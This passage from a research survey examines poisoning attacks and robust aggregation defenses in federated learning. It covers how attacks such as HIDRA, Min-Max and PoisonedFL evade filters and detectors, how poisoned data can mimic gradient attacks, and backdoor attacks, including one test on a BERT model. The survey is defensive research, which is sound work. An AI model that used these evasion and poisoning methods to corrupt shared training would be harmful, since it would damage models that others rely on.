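Here $w_t$ is the global model and $\hat H^t$ estimates how the gradient changes as the model moves. For example, if a worker's previous gradient was 1, the gradient rises by 2 per unit of parameter change, and the parameter has moved by 0.1, the predicted gradient is 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2. The server averages each worker's prediction errors over several rounds. If the workers fall into distinct groups, it removes the group with the larger errors and restarts training. This assumes that honest updates are more predictable than invented ones because they are computed from fixed data.

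PoisonedFL's updates are very consistent, and FLDetector classified all the fake workers as honest on every dataset. But the results above show that FLDetector was also vulnerable to two attacks from 2021 that predate it, Min-Max and Min-Sum. On each of the four datasets, at least one of them did as much damage as PoisonedFL or more. FLDetector's designers reported success against attacks tailored to it, but the only published untargeted attack they tested was Fang and colleagues', which FLDetector does stop.

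FLDetector can also make an attack more damaging. In these tests, the server removed suspected workers and then combined the remaining updates using the median. On MNIST, the Min-Max attack raised the median's error to 8.5% without FLDetector and to 95.2% with it, probably because FLDetector removed honest workers and left the hostile ones in the majority. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found that FLDetector often misidentifies workers when their data differ.

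Xie, Fang and Gong also designed a detector for PoisonedFL that flags workers whose updates rarely change sign. It worked until they had each fake worker flip somewhat more than 8% of its signs at random and give the flipped parameters tiny values. Detection accuracy then fell to zero, and the attack still ruined the model.

### Trusted data in 2025 and 2026

Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) use trusted data differently in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*. The server uses its trusted examples to measure the loss of each worker's model, splits the workers into low-loss and high-loss groups, and averages the models in the low-loss group. With five of ten workers hostile, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at least 64.9%, compared with 67.0% without an attack.

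These conditions were much easier than those FLTrust faced. All the workers had similar data, the server held 4,000 to 5,000 trusted examples instead of 100, and the attacks were flipped labels, reversed updates and random noise. MultiKrum did about as well on CIFAR-10, although it failed under flipped labels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Kritharakis and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack, and the algorithm as described seems vulnerable to a simple one. The server starts its two groups from the lowest and the highest loss. If one hostile worker sends a model with a very high loss, that model will be alone in the high-loss group, and the server will average the other four hostile models with the honest ones.

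*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) avoids collecting root data by having the server generate its own reference dataset. *FoggyTrust* (2026) keeps FLTrust's scores but computes them within small groups of workers. The grouping helps against manipulated updates, but not against flipped labels on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Updates computed from wrong labels look plausible and resemble each other, and a few misplaced trust scores matter more in a group of ten workers than among 100.

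FLTrust is still used to defend fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), honest workers had average trust scores of 0.38 to 0.43 and hostile ones 0.16 to 0.29, so a hostile update carried roughly 40% to 75% of the weight of an honest one. All ten workers had a positive score in every round, so FLTrust never excluded any of them. It slowed a backdoor considerably but did not keep it out of the model.

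## Provable high-dimensional defenses and the versions that can be run

FLTrust scores each update separately, so it doesn't detect when many hostile workers push in the same direction. Statisticians have developed estimators that check for this kind of joint push without needing trusted data. Their error bounds also lack the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ that appears in the bounds for the median and trimmed mean. In the experiments of *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), the error of all earlier methods grew with the dimension, while the error of the paper's new filter was almost indistinguishable from sampling noise.

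### Finding hostile updates that push together

Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates scatter with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A typical honest update lies about 1,000 from the honest average, so a hostile update at that distance looks normal. If 10% of the updates are hostile and all lie at that distance in the same direction, they move the average by 100. But they also raise the variance along that direction to about 90,000, compared with 1 for the honest updates alone.

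Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, give the general argument. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the updates moves the average by $\delta$, those updates must lie about $\delta/\varepsilon$ away on average, which adds at least

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

to the variance in that direction. Hostile updates that point in random directions mostly cancel out, so the server can leave them in.

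The filtering method uses this as follows:

1. The server averages the updates and finds the direction in which they vary most. This is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, a $d \times d$ table of how the parameters vary together.
2. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold $\xi$, the server uses the average.
3. Otherwise it measures each update's squared distance $\tau_i$ from the average along that direction and multiplies the update's weight by $1 - \tau_i/\tau_{\max}$. The farthest update loses all its weight.
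4. It repeats these steps with the new weights.

DnC also removes updates along the direction of greatest variance, but computes that direction only once. The filter recomputes it after each removal, because hostile workers may have split their updates among several directions. The threshold is usually between 4.5 and 9 times the largest honest variance, since a lower one would remove too many honest updates.

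A recent version by Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, has an explicit error bound. With $f$ hostile workers out of $n$,

$$\|F - \bar v\|^2 \leq \frac{6f}{n-f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2 \lambda_{\max}$$

where $\bar v$ is the honest average and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the honest updates in any one direction. If 20 of 100 workers are hostile, the error is at most 1.6 standard deviations in the noisiest direction. The corresponding bounds for the median and trimmed mean replace $\lambda_{\max}$ with the total variance over all coordinates. If the noise is spread evenly, that total is $d$ times as large, so for a model with 320,000 parameters the error bound is 566 times as large, apart from constants. If nearly all the noise lies in one direction, the filter's bound has no such advantage.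 *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) finds that a bound of this kind can also improve the guarantee for the whole training run by up to $\sqrt{d}$.

### Splitting the model into blocks

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, applied filtering to federated learning. For bowl-shaped losses and $N$ examples per worker, they proved that the best versions bring the trained parameters to within about

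$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{N} + \frac{d}{nN}}$$

of the best possible ones, up to constants and logarithms. Here $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of the gradient in any one direction. The median's bound under the same assumption is $\sqrt{d}$ times as large. The second term contains $d$ too, but it is ordinary sampling error that remains even when every worker is honest.

The filter is hard to run because the covariance matrix is so large, with about 100 billion entries for a small image network of 320,000 parameters. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that finding the top direction for 10,000 parameters takes about 150 seconds on one processor core, and the time grows with the cube of the number of parameters. At 320,000 parameters, finding one direction would take 57 days, and the filter may need dozens of directions in every round.

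Zhu and colleagues therefore cut each layer of the network into blocks of 1,000 parameters, ran the filter on each block separately and joined the results. In tests with 100 workers, 20 of them hostile, this version did consistently well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST under six published attacks, while every older rule in the comparison failed against at least one. Their threat model gave the hostile workers complete knowledge of the system, but none of the six attacks was designed to defeat the filter. One sentence in the paper's theory section mentions, without details, that splitting the parameters into $K$ groups carries a statistical penalty of $\sqrt{K}$.

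### Staying below the threshold in every block

Choudhary and colleagues built an attack, HIDRA, around the filter's stopping rule. In each block, all the hostile workers send the same vector. It lies at a distance $D$ from the honest average, in the direction that pulls the average toward zero and so stops the model from learning. The attacker knows the threshold and chooses the largest distance that keeps the variance below it:

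$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\xi - \sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2}}, \qquad \text{shift of the average} = \varepsilon D$$

Now $\sigma^2$ is the largest honest variance within the block. With 20% of the workers hostile and a threshold of $4.5\sigma^2$, $D$ is about $4.5\sigma$ and the average moves by $0.91\sigma$. The updates pass the filter's first check, and every hostile update keeps its full weight.

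A shift of $0.91\sigma$ is about as much as the theory permits, and in one block it might do little harm. But the attacker gets the same shift in every block. Blocks cover different parameters, so their shifts are at right angles to each other and combine by Pythagoras's theorem. With $c$ blocks the total is

$$\sqrt{(0.91\sigma)^2 + \cdots + (0.91\sigma)^2} = 0.91\sigma\sqrt{c}$$

The network with 320,000 parameters has about 320 blocks, so the total is $16\sigma$. The larger network for CIFAR-10, with 1.7 million parameters, has 1,700 blocks and a total of $37\sigma$.

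Choudhary and colleagues describe the result as a bias of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$, the same as for the median. This is correct for a fixed block size, but it leaves out a constant factor. If every parameter were its own block, the total for the smaller network would be $514\sigma$ instead of $16\sigma$, so in theory blocks of 1,000 still keep much of the filter's advantage.

The block-wise filter wasn't enough in practice. Choudhary and colleagues tested it with Zhu and colleagues' block size and threshold, again with 20 of 100 workers hostile. The shift they measured matched their formula almost exactly as the number of parameters grew. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the filter lost.

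| Dataset | Attacker sees all honest updates | Attacker sees only its own workers' updates |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62 | 26 |

HIDRA lowered accuracy on MNIST from 94% to 7%, while older attacks lowered accuracy by less than 5 points against the same defense. With only 5% of the workers hostile, HIDRA lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 74 points, though on MNIST and CIFAR-10 most of the damage appeared only when the hostile share was between 10% and 20%.

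The filter stopped Fang and colleagues' attack on trimmed mean, removing every hostile update in the 20 rounds tested. But it removed them one at a time, and each removal took so long that Choudhary and colleagues did not finish the experiment. An attacker can therefore slow the server down even when the filter prevents them from biasing the model.

### What the theorem covers

HIDRA is consistent with the theorem about the full filter. In a single block, the attack reaches the proven limit, which shows that the limit can't be much lower. Zhu and colleagues' convergence theorem also concerns a server that filters whole updates, but their good test results come from the block-wise version, which has only the weaker guarantee that follows from adding up the limits for each block.

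Filtering whole updates would remove the factor of $\sqrt{c}$, but according to Diakonikolas and Kane, the theorem also requires the number of updates to be at least of order $d/\varepsilon$. For 320,000 parameters and a hostile share of 20%, that is about 1.6 million workers, and the experiments had 100.

This condition matters because 80 honest updates can differ from their average in at most 79 directions. If the noise has a variance of 1 in each of 320,000 coordinates, all of it falls in those 79 directions, with a variance of about 4,000 in each. The server has to set its threshold above that to keep the honest updates, which also lets larger attacks through. By a rough calculation for this case, HIDRA could shift the full filter's average by about 58 and the block-wise filter's by about 74. Splitting the model would then account for only a small part of the damage.

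Real honest updates vary more in some directions than in others, which should favor the full filter. Choudhary and colleagues didn't run the full filter on these networks, so their accuracy results don't show how much of the loss came from the blocks. Allouah and colleagues' bound needs no minimum number of workers, but only because it uses the variance of the honest updates the server actually received. In this example, $\lambda_{\max}$ would be about 4,000.

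### Filters that handle the whole model

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computational obstacle is fundamental. They constructed a family of inputs for which any rule with a dimension-independent bound could also be used to find the direction of greatest variance, with little extra computation. A fast rule would therefore give a fast way to find that direction, but they knew of no method for general inputs that avoids computation of order $d^3$.

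This argument is weak for a server with few workers. The same paper estimates that approximate methods take roughly $n^2 d$ operations. With 100 workers and 320,000 parameters, that is 3.2 billion operations, about ten million times fewer than $d^3$. The server can compute the inner product of every pair of updates and find the top direction from that 100-by-100 table, without forming the covariance matrix. So the blocks were not necessary for the networks in these experiments.

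Making the blocks larger is a poor compromise. The attacker's total shift falls with the square root of the block size, so halving it means increasing the blocks from 1,000 parameters to 4,000. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, measured about 35 seconds per training step with the smaller blocks and 172 seconds with the larger ones.

Allouah and colleagues avoid blocks by using the power method, which starts from a random direction and repeatedly multiplies it by the updates until it points along the direction of greatest variance. They ran this filter on a model with 431,080 parameters. The filter has no threshold for an attacker to stay below, because the server keeps reducing weights until their total falls below $n-2f$, then returns whichever average along the way had the smallest top variance. They tested it only against four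 older attacks, including small reversals and *A Little Is Enough*, so how it would do against an attacker who knows the filter is an open question. A few months later, *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) still described filters of this type as impractical in high dimensions because they need $d^2$ memory.

Lee and colleagues designed their filter, RandEigen, in response to HIDRA, and two of them, Kolluri and Saxena, also designed that attack. The server first compresses each update with a random projection that roughly preserves distances, which reduces about 262,000 parameters to around 1,250 numbers with the paper's settings. It then finds the direction of largest variance in the compressed data and uses it to choose which full updates to remove. The server repeats this until the largest variance barely changes from one step to the next,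 so it doesn't need to know the variance of the honest updates in advance.

The table shows accuracy under HIDRA when 20% of the workers are hostile. The last row is for BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a text is positive or negative.

| Task | RandEigen | Block-wise filter | No attack, plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.4% | 9.8% | 94.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 76.8% | 10.1% | 81.1% |
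| BERT | 92.7% | 43.7% | 94.5% |

RandEigen also took about 2 seconds per training step, compared with 37 to 40 for the block-wise filter.

These results show RandEigen stops this version of HIDRA, which Lee and colleagues concede "overfits to sharp thresholds used by the defense". RandEigen removed both the blocks and the threshold, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. Lee and colleagues didn't design an attack on the new stopping rule. An attacker might, for example, arrange the hostile updates so that removing some of them barely changes the largest variance, causing the server to stop filtering too early.

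RandEigen's guarantee is also loose. For a hostile share $\varepsilon$ of at most 1/12, the theorem limits the expected error of the version without compression to

$$\sqrt{20}\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon}+2\right)$$

times the honest standard deviation in the noisiest direction, and Lee and colleagues argue that compression hardly changes this. The bound doesn't contain $d$, but it is 116 standard deviations when $\varepsilon$ is 1/12 and about 900 when only 1% of the workers are hostile. A guarantee that gets weaker as the attackers become fewer can't be close to the true worst case. The tests with 20% hostile workers were outside its range altogether. Lee and colleagues also exclude attacks that bias each round only slightly and still reach their goal over the whole training run, which is how *A Little Is Enough* works.

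## Federated learning in production: where the attacks were overstated

Most of the attacks described so far needed at least 5% to 10% of the workers to do serious damage, and Choudhary and colleagues gave HIDRA's attacker 20 of 100. Breaking into 5% to 10% of a few dozen machines means compromising a handful, but in a popular phone app it means compromising many millions of devices. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar and colleagues asked how much of the danger remains if the attacker can't get that many. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had designed the Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks, and their two coauthors worked at Google, which runs Gboard.

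### Two plausible attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an attacker by three either-or choices. It either breaks into devices and sends whatever numbers it likes (model poisoning) or only corrupts the data on them (data poisoning). It either sees the current global model or doesn't. And it either adapts throughout training or prepares everything once, before training starts. Of the eight combinations, they consider two realistic:

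- an attacker who breaks into devices, sees the model and adapts in every round
- an attacker who corrupts data once and never sees the model

The choices depend on each other, which rules out the rest. Anyone who controls the training software on a phone can read the model there. Anyone who can read the model has already broken in, and has no reason to settle for a weaker attack. And an attacker who can't see the model has nothing to adapt to. (A phone's keyboard does contain a model, but not the copy that is in training.)

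Both attackers know the aggregation rule and the data on their own devices, but not the honest workers' data. The conclusions therefore don't depend on keeping the rule secret.

### The price of a phone

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone costs about $25, not counting the work of taking control of it, so 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million and 25% would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker could instead rent phones that someone else has hacked, or hide malicious code in a popular app. Either way, the attacker has to evade malware scanners and Android's device checks, and needs engineers to keep up with changes in the training code. A team with those skills could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the company might reach a double-digit percentage of the phones, but could probably also control the server,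 in which case no aggregation rule would help.

Shejwalkar and colleagues based their limits of 0.01% for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning on surveys and discussions among specialists, not on measurements. A government could afford an attack costing $2.5 million, or ten times that. They also assume that the provider keeps out fake participants. PoisonedFL relies on simulated phones, which cost far less than $25 each. Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it deploys federated learning.

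### Plain averaging with very few hostile workers

The experiments simulated services with 1,000 to 34,000 workers, with the server picking 25 or 50 per round. The data poisoner flipped labels and added noisy copies of the mislabeled examples. The model poisoner used published attacks and a new one, which trains the model to make more errors and then scales the resulting update to do the most damage under the server's aggregation rule. Against plain averaging, all the model poisoning attacks amount to sending an enormous update in a bad direction.

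The table shows accuracy with plain averaging.

| Dataset | Workers | Picked per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% hostile | Model poisoning, 0.01% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that averaging is highly robust in practice. The data poisoning results support this, but the model poisoning results are less reassuring. They treat a loss of 3 to 7 points as significant for a commercial service, and two of the losses in the last column are larger. They also report inconsistent losses for FEMNIST. The figures above are from the introduction, but the results section gives about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning.

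Averaging survives because the server rarely picks a hostile worker. If a share $M$ of the workers is hostile and the server picks $n$ at random, the chance that a round includes at least one is

$$1-(1-M)^n$$

If $M = 0.01\%$ of workers are hostile and the server picks $n = 50$ workers per round, each round has a 0.5% chance of including a hostile one. A single enormous update from that worker ruins the model, and a run of 500 rounds has a 92% chance of including such a round. The reported accuracy is still good because Shejwalkar and colleagues report the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, which is probably its accuracy before the server first picked a hostile worker. An operator would get the same result only by testing the model regularly and going back to an earlier version after a collapse.

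The protection also depends on the server picking few workers. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that picking more makes model poisoning more damaging to undefended plain averaging, and they mention that production systems may pick up to 5,000 per round. At that number, if 0.01% of workers were hostile, at least one would be picked in 39% of rounds, and plain averaging would probably fail within the first few rounds.

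### A limit on length

A norm limit fixes most of this. The server chooses a maximum length $\tau$, shrinks any longer update to that length and averages the results. With a limit of 1, the −59 from the ten-worker example becomes −1, and the average is 0.8 instead of −5. This is centered clipping with the reference point fixed at zero. It takes hardly more computation than averaging, whereas MultiKrum with 5,000 workers has to compute about 12.5 million distances per round.

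With up to 1% of workers hostile, norm limits, MultiKrum and trimmed mean each lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on all three datasets, even though the attacker knew $\tau$. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% hostile, the norm limit lost less than 5 points and the other two rules were unaffected. The losses were small partly because a hostile share of 0.1% can move the average by at most $0.001\tau$ in a typical round. Even a push that never changes direction therefore adds up to only $5\tau$ over the whole run, compared with $1{,}000\tau$ at a hostile share of 20%.

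Capping how many examples each worker may use also helps against data poisoning. The average worker had about 20 examples for FEMNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. With up to 1% of workers hostile, the attacks did negligible damage on these datasets, even when the server used plain averaging and hostile workers used 1,000 times the average number of examples.

The more elaborate rules can reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 workers holding different data, averaging, trimmed mean and norm limits all reached 86.6% accuracy, while Bulyan reached 81.1% and Krum only 46.9%. A provider who installed Krum as a precaution would have lost about 40 points, far more than plain averaging lost under any attack in the table above.

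### What this overturned

Blanchard and colleagues proved that one Byzantine worker can control any weighted average, and this is still true in every round the worker joins. But a norm limit did as well as the alternatives at every share of Byzantine workers below 1%, so it doesn't follow that a large service needs a sophisticated aggregation rule.

The results for larger shares of hostile workers still hold. With 10% of the workers hostile, the attacks also did real damage to the robust rules, and on FEMNIST trimmed mean lost more accuracy than the norm limit did. Shejwalkar and colleagues also criticize earlier defense designers for testing with very basic attacks.

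For small federations, the conclusion that the attacks were overstated rests more on argument than on experiment. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested data poisoning among 50 organizations and found no effect on plain averaging. They did not test model poisoning there because they consider it unrealistic for someone to break into a bank or hospital and stay long enough to manipulate a whole training run. But most of the laboratory attacks used 25 to 100 workers and let the attacker send any numbers, so they were model poisoning in small federations. These attacks work if someone gets in, so the disagreement is about how likely a break-in is.

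The study also leaves out backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that label flipping can plant a backdoor even in systems with the best defenses, although it has no effect on undefended systems when used as an untargeted attack.

### Fifty defense papers

Unrealistic attackers are only one way for an experiment to mislead. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, reviewed the experiments in 50 papers that proposed defenses and found four common flaws:

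- Almost 40% tested only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels.
- Close to half gave all workers similar data.
- About 30% relied mainly or entirely on MNIST.
- About 40% had workers send a single gradient per round instead of training locally for a while, which makes learning slower.

More than 95% left out the strongest attacks known in 2023, although some of the papers are older than those attacks.

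The choice of dataset alone can determine whether a defense appears to work. A designer who tested trimmed mean only on MNIST would have concluded that it works, because Fang and colleagues' attack, with 20% of workers hostile, lowered accuracy there from 98.7% to 96.7%. The same attack lowered accuracy from 82% to 65% on FEMNIST and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10.

Slow training makes attacks look stronger. In one MNIST experiment where workers sent a single gradient each round, an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds. When Khan and colleagues let the workers train locally, the model needed only 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered accuracy by only 2 points because the attacker had less time. Many attacks were designed for the slower setting, including seven of the eight attacks that manipulate updates in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues.

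Khan and colleagues then retested FedRecover, a method for repairing a model after an attack. The server stores every update during training. Once it has identified the hostile workers, it replays training without them. It estimates most of the honest workers' updates from the stored ones and only occasionally requests exact updates. On MNIST, this raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, one point short of training with honest workers only. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the repaired models fell 11 and 19 points short of that standard.

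Those tests assumed that the server had found every hostile worker. When it missed half of them and wrongly removed half of the honest ones, FedRecover reached 59% on FEMNIST, compared with 57% for the unrepaired model and 82% for training with honest workers only.

*Decoding FL Defenses*, a follow-up by Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), added two flaws to the list. Only 24% of the papers tested systems with very many devices, and only 4% checked whether accuracy varied between workers. The way researchers divide data among workers also affects the measured accuracy. Fang and colleagues had sorted workers into groups with the same mix of classes inside each group, which makes honest updates easier to recognize. Under their attack on Fashion-MNIST, trimmed mean kept 75% accuracy with this division and 59% when every worker had its own mix. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack lowered accuracy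 to 51% when every worker had its own mix.

Khan and colleagues also built an adaptive attack on FLDetector, the defense that predicts each worker's next update. The hostile worker computes the same prediction, adds a malicious change about as large as an ordinary prediction error, and sends the result. At least some hostile workers escaped detection in all but one of the settings they tried. On FEMNIST, all of them escaped, but FLDetector had also missed every worker using Fang and colleagues' older attack on that dataset, so the failure there didn't require an adaptive attacker.

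### Matching a gradient attack with poisoned data

Shejwalkar and colleagues allow ten times as many hostile workers for data poisoning as for model poisoning because corrupting data is easier and, in their view, much less harmful. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) challenges the claim that data poisoning is much less harmful. It proves that, under certain conditions, poisoned data can do everything that arbitrary gradients can.

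Their theorem covers personalized federated learning, where each user $i$ has a local model $\theta_i$ in addition to the shared global model $\rho$. In the simplest version, training minimizes

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i, D_i) + \lambda \sum_i \|\rho - \theta_i\|^2$$

The first sum fits each local model to its user's data $D_i$, and the second pulls the local models and the global model together. For given local models, the best $\rho$ is their average.

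Suppose an attacker can drive the global model to some target by sending gradients that settle down to a fixed vector $g$. The attacker can get the same result with data:

1. It finds the local model that would exert the same pull on the target, which is $\theta = \rho - g/(2\lambda)$.
2. It invents questions and answers them as that model would.
3. It supplies enough of this data that training fits its local model to $\theta$. The global model then ends up as close to the target as the attacker wants.

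The −59 attack works this way too. Nine honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 1. To move the global model to −5, the attacker needs a local model of −59. If the model multiplies each input by its one parameter, the attacker can submit inputs paired with −59 times their value. It then does every computation honestly, so checking its computations would not reveal the attack.

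Shejwalkar and colleagues had argued that data can't produce arbitrary updates. For example, the slope of $\max(x, y)$ with respect to $x$ is 0 or 1 whatever the data. The theorem is compatible with this because it guarantees a match only at the end of training, not at each update.

The theorem requires convex (bowl-shaped) losses, a constant learning rate, and attacker gradients that converge. Deep neural networks don't meet these conditions, but Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest that the result essentially applies when training changes only a network's last layer, provided the attacker can create inputs that produce whatever internal values it needs. The theorem also sets no limit on how much data the attacker needs, so a cap on examples per worker might stop the attack.

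They also found a simple protection, replacing the squared distance in the second sum with the plain distance. Each user's pull on the global model then can't exceed $\lambda$, however extreme that user's data. In the example, the global model becomes the median, 1. This limits a user's influence much as a norm limit does.

Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, extended the idea to neural networks by computing a malicious gradient and then searching for data points that would produce it. In a worst-case scenario, poisoning as little as 1% of the data points reduced a network's accuracy to chance. An attacker can therefore submit more harmful data than flipped labels, and the small losses from data poisoning in *Back to the Drawing Board* may understate the risk. Even so, according to *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*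 (2025), Byzantine failures harm a model's performance on new data more than data poisoning does.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Khan and colleagues' 2025 study includes one of the larger simulations, with about 300,000 users of the programming site Stack Overflow as workers and 50 picked per round. An attack badly damaged a model trained with plain averaging when 20% of the workers were hostile, but had no effect when less than 2% were.

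The attack was probably too weak for this result to be strong support for averaging. When 2% of workers are hostile, about 64% of rounds include at least one, and a single worker can dominate an average if nothing limits the length of its update. The simulated attack, adapted from Fang and colleagues, evidently didn't dominate the average. The server also applied the average through Adam, an optimizer that evens out step sizes, which may have weakened the attack.

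In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retested six backdoor attacks against plain averaging. Their realistic setting has 100 workers with different data, devices and connections. The server picks ten at random each round, and 1% to 10% of the workers are hostile. Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets under idealized conditions, but the results under realistic conditions depended heavily on the data. On Texas100, a dataset of hospital records, one attack remained effective while three others rarely worked. On Purchase, a backdoor worked well at one particular share of hostile workers, but the model's normal accuracy collapsed at that share, which an operator would notice. On CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, several backdoors still succeeded often.

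Chen and colleagues overstate the attacker's difficulties in one respect. They calculate that if the server picks 10% of the workers each round, an attack lasting five consecutive rounds has a 0.001% chance. This is the chance that one particular worker is picked in all five rounds. But an attacker who controls ten of the 100 workers will have at least one of them picked in every one of the five rounds about 13% of the time.

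Programming errors also inflated the measured success of some published attacks. The code review for *BackFed*, another benchmark of backdoor attacks, found such errors in the official code of several attacks.

All of these studies rely on simulations and cost estimates, and none describes an attack on a deployed federated system. Many systems would be exposed if attackers were active. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues compared, only three list a robust aggregation rule such as Krum or Bulyan. The lack of known incidents is weak evidence that such attacks aren't worth the cost, because providers can easily miss backdoors and small losses of accuracy.

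## What the broken defenses share and where they differ

Researchers had overestimated the attacks in production systems, but in most of the other cases they had overestimated the defense. The table lists the main broken defenses, with the year each appeared and the year of the first published attack that broke it.

| Defense | Guarantee | Attacks the designers tried | What broke it | What the attacker needed | Stood | What survived |
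|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Training ends at a zero gradient if honest noise is small | Random noise, huge reversed gradient | One large change to a single coordinate, later a small reversal | The rule and an estimate of the honest average | 2017–2018 | The proof |
| Median, trimmed mean | Nearly the best parameters, for bowl-shaped losses | Flipped labels | Small shifts toward one side | Its own workers' data | 2018–2019 | The proofs |
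| Bulyan | A limited shift in each coordinate | Single-coordinate attack | A small shift in every coordinate | Its own workers' data | 2018–2019 | The limit per coordinate |
| FLTrust | Convergence with any number of hostile workers | Published attacks and one built for FLTrust | The same random direction for thousands of rounds | The models the server sends out | 2020–2024 | Hostile workers can't reverse the server's step |
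| Centered clipping with momentum | Convergence with up to 10% hostile workers and similar data | Four published attacks | A sideways push from the server's last result | The models the server sends out | 2021–2022 | The proof, and good accuracy within its limits |
| Block-wise filter | Near-optimal error, but for a filter on whole updates | Six published attacks | A push in each block, just below the threshold | The rule, its threshold and its own workers' data | 2022–2023 | The theorem about the full filter |
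| FLDetector | Assumes that honest updates are more predictable | One published untargeted attack and some tailored ones | Min-Max and Min-Sum | No knowledge of the rule | Both attacks are older (2021) | It stops the older attack on some datasets |

In the first six rows, the attacker didn't need to see any honest workers' updates, although seeing them sometimes made the attack stronger. The threat model of Blanchard and colleagues already allowed a stronger attacker than these attacks required, but their experiments made little use of the attacker's extra abilities.

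How long a defense went unbroken is weak evidence of its strength. FLTrust lasted longest, but on one dataset an attack from 2021 did almost as much damage as the one that broke it in 2024.

### Five causes that overlap

| Cause | Clearest case | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| The guarantee concerned a stand-in for the real goal | Krum (a zero gradient instead of a useful model) | Median, trimmed mean, Bulyan |
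| The test attack had the wrong size | Krum (a reversal so large that the rule was sure to discard it) | Bulyan, block-wise filter |
| The server judged each round singly | Trimmed mean | Krum, median, Bulyan, FLTrust |
| The attacker could see the reference point | Centered clipping | None |
| The version that ran was not the version with the proof | Block-wise filter | Loosely, median and centered clipping |

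Many of the proofs still held after the defenses were broken, because they bounded a stand-in, such as a distance or a gradient, while the operator wants a model that classifies digits correctly. FLTrust is the exception, because its theorem was too general.

According to Baruch and colleagues, earlier work on both attacks and defenses assumed that only large changes do harm, partly because training often converges better with a little random noise. That assumption holds for random errors, but not when an attacker chooses the direction of the errors.

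Unlike the other causes, judging each round on its own is a flaw that better testing could have revealed sooner but not fixed. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that every method that ignores which worker sent what has an unavoidable error, which grows without limit as the bowl-shaped loss gets flatter.

Attackers' ability to see a defense's reference point only partly explains why these defenses failed. The sideways push on centered clipping still did much of its damage when the attacker started from the honest average rather than the reference point. FLTrust failed even though its reference point was secret.

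The server's program differed from the procedure in the proof only for the block-wise filter, and even there a rough calculation suggests that having too few workers mattered more than filtering in blocks. For the median and centered clipping, the server used the formula from the proof, but under conditions the proof excluded.

Krum and Bulyan each fit three of these groups. Each repair addressed the most recent attack, and because the causes overlap, fixing one often left another in place. Bulyan closed the gap that let attacks on a single coordinate through, but a year later small shifts that added up over many rounds broke it. Worker momentum made those shifts much less effective, but the next attack exploited the slowly moving reference point that momentum produces.

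Some failures fit none of the five groups. FLDetector failed against attacks that were already public when it appeared, so its designers could have found the failure by running them. Krum and the median failed on unbalanced data with no attacker present, and DnC failed when the handwriting in the workers' data differed. In these last two cases, honest workers' updates differed more than the rule could handle, and such failures probably deserve their own group. Differences between honest workers also made the attack on centered clipping far more damaging.

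The production study by Shejwalkar and colleagues doesn't fit either, since no aggregation rule was at fault. The laboratory attacks worked as described, but they used a larger share of hostile workers than an attacker could hope to control on a large phone service.

### Image classifiers

Defenses for image classifiers provide a check on this pattern because they face a different kind of attack. The attacker leaves the trained model alone and changes a picture's pixels so that the classifier gets the answer wrong, but too slightly for people to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. The attacker usually finds one by computing how the model's loss depends on each pixel, then changing the pixels step by step to increase the loss.

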